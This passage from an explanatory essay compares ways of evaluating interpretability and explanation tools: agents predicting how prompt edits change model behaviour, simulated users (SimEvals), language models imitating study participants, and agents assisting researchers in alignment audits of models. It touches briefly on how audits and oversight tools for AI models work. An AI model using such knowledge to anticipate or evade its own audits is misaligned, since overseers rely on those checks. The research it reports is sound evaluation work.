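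Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from language models instead of planting it, then edited the prompts to see what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

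They then gave an agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The agent worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools:

- sparse autoencoders
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity
- natural-language autoencoders, which turn that activity into a written description

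None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. The result held for two investigated models and for agents from three companies, so it is less tied to one agent than the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues. The agents did use the tools' output, which sometimes corrected a prediction and sometimes misled them. The output usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The written descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

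This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to predict a model's behaviour with these tools, but the task doesn't fairly test everything they might do. Sparse autoencoders helped find the scepticism about regulation by suggesting a topic that the agent hadn't thought of, and they couldn't help in that way here because each question already included a possible cause. Predicting the effect of an edit is also a proxy task. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions have no use in themselves, since anyone with access to the model could just run the edit.

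### Simulated users

Researchers have also tried to replace participants when the display is meant for people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The researcher trains an ordinary machine-learning model on what a participant would see, together with the correct answers, and then tests it on new cases. If the model does well, the display contains the information the task needs. The method is similar to the ideal-user calculation, but more practical because it uses a trained model in place of the ideal user.

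Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people from Mechanical Turk, 20 for each display in each task. The displays included LIME, SHAP and a GAM, which is a transparent model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. One task was to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. The other was to detect whether someone had replaced some people's ages in the training data with the average.

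| Display | Effect of a feature: simulated | Effect of a feature: people | Corrupted data: simulated | Corrupted data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the simulation identified which displays helped people, even though LIME was the best in one and among the worst in the other. But the simulation poorly predicted how well people would do. With LIME, the simulated user was 92.9% accurate on the first task after four training examples. People had 15 practice questions with feedback, and many but not all learned to use the display.

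A simulation is therefore more useful for ruling out displays than for choosing between good ones. If a trained model can't find the answer in a display, people probably won't either, unless they know something the model doesn't. But people may still miss an answer that the model finds.

The fraud study provides a harder test because its participants were professionals. The simulation's overall comparison, described earlier, agreed with the real analysts' results. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* also checks individual transactions. The simulated analysts' output predicted which transactions the real analysts would call fraudulent with an AUC between 0.68 and 0.73, but the fraud model's own score did about as well, so the simulation did not reproduce how analysts decide.

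With TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, simulated analysts did almost as well when they saw only the score and the six listed features as when they also saw the full transaction. Real analysts might save time with the shorter display, but only an experiment with them could confirm it.

### Language models that imitate participants

Language models can also take the participant's place, working through the same questions with the same explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests 14 models on adapted versions of five earlier studies. The researchers measured how closely each model's ordering of the displays matched people's, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.65.

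It is reasonable to argue that a language model might rank the explanation types correctly even if its scores are wrong. In one of the studies, people who learned from counterfactuals later scored 63.6%, and those who learned from causal explanations scored 61.4%. If a language model scores 10 points too high with both, counterfactuals still come first. If it scores 10 points too high with counterfactuals and 13 too high with causal explanations, it gets 73.6% and 74.4%, and the order reverses. The order is sure to hold only if the two errors differ by less than the real gap, which was just 2.2 points here.

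Language models are therefore most reliable when the displays differ greatly, which is when a team least needs help. Expert studies often compare displays that differ by a few points.

The average of 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the five comparisons had only three displays, and half of all random orderings of three items would score 0.5 or more. Only one of the five original studies used professionals, 70 healthcare workers who each used one of three dashboards to improve a model's training data. The language models averaged 0.57 on that study, but two of them scored −0.5 and only five had intervals entirely above zero.

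The researchers also point out that asking a model the same question many times does not reproduce the differences between people. The intervals describe how consistently a model answers, so they can be narrow even if radiologists would disagree with each other. In a text-classification task, the models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help. For the same reason, a model that already reads X-rays well would be a poor substitute for a doctor who needs assistance.

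Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, with 30 people in a test of software that learns someone's writing preferences. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating people accurately. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to compare explanations on a much larger scale than a human study could, but treats the results as an approximation and a reason to invest in human studies later.

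### Whose work the test is about

Whether agents are suitable participants depends on who will use the tool. In 2025, Anthropic was already using agents in its audit of Claude Opus 4. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude trained other models by itself to improve their results on public safety benchmarks. If a laboratory is choosing a tool for such an agent, the agent is the intended user, and human participants would be stand-ins. The laboratory would still want its test cases to include natural behaviours, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well, so an old ranking of tools could mislead.

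If researchers will read the tool's output themselves, success with agents is only indirect evidence that the tool will help them. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes fail where a person wouldn't, for instance by losing track during a long investigation. A tool that keeps an organised record of findings could therefore help an agent a great deal and a human auditor hardly at all, while a tool that draws a chart could do the reverse.

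Many audits now involve both a researcher and an agent, as in Treutlein and colleagues' game. The fair test is then to have each pair audit some models with the tool and others without it, and to rotate the models between the two conditions. This again requires human experts, who are scarce, but agents can reduce how many comparisons those experts need to make.

Suppose a team has 12 candidate tools and eight researchers willing to spend a day on the study. It could test all 12 with agents, then give the researchers the two that the agents did best with, plus one chosen at random from the other ten. If the researchers do clearly better with the third tool than with the other two, the team has learned that it can't rely on agents to choose tools for people. Testing the third tool takes up a third of the researchers' time, but without it the team couldn't find out whether the agents had eliminated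 a useful tool.
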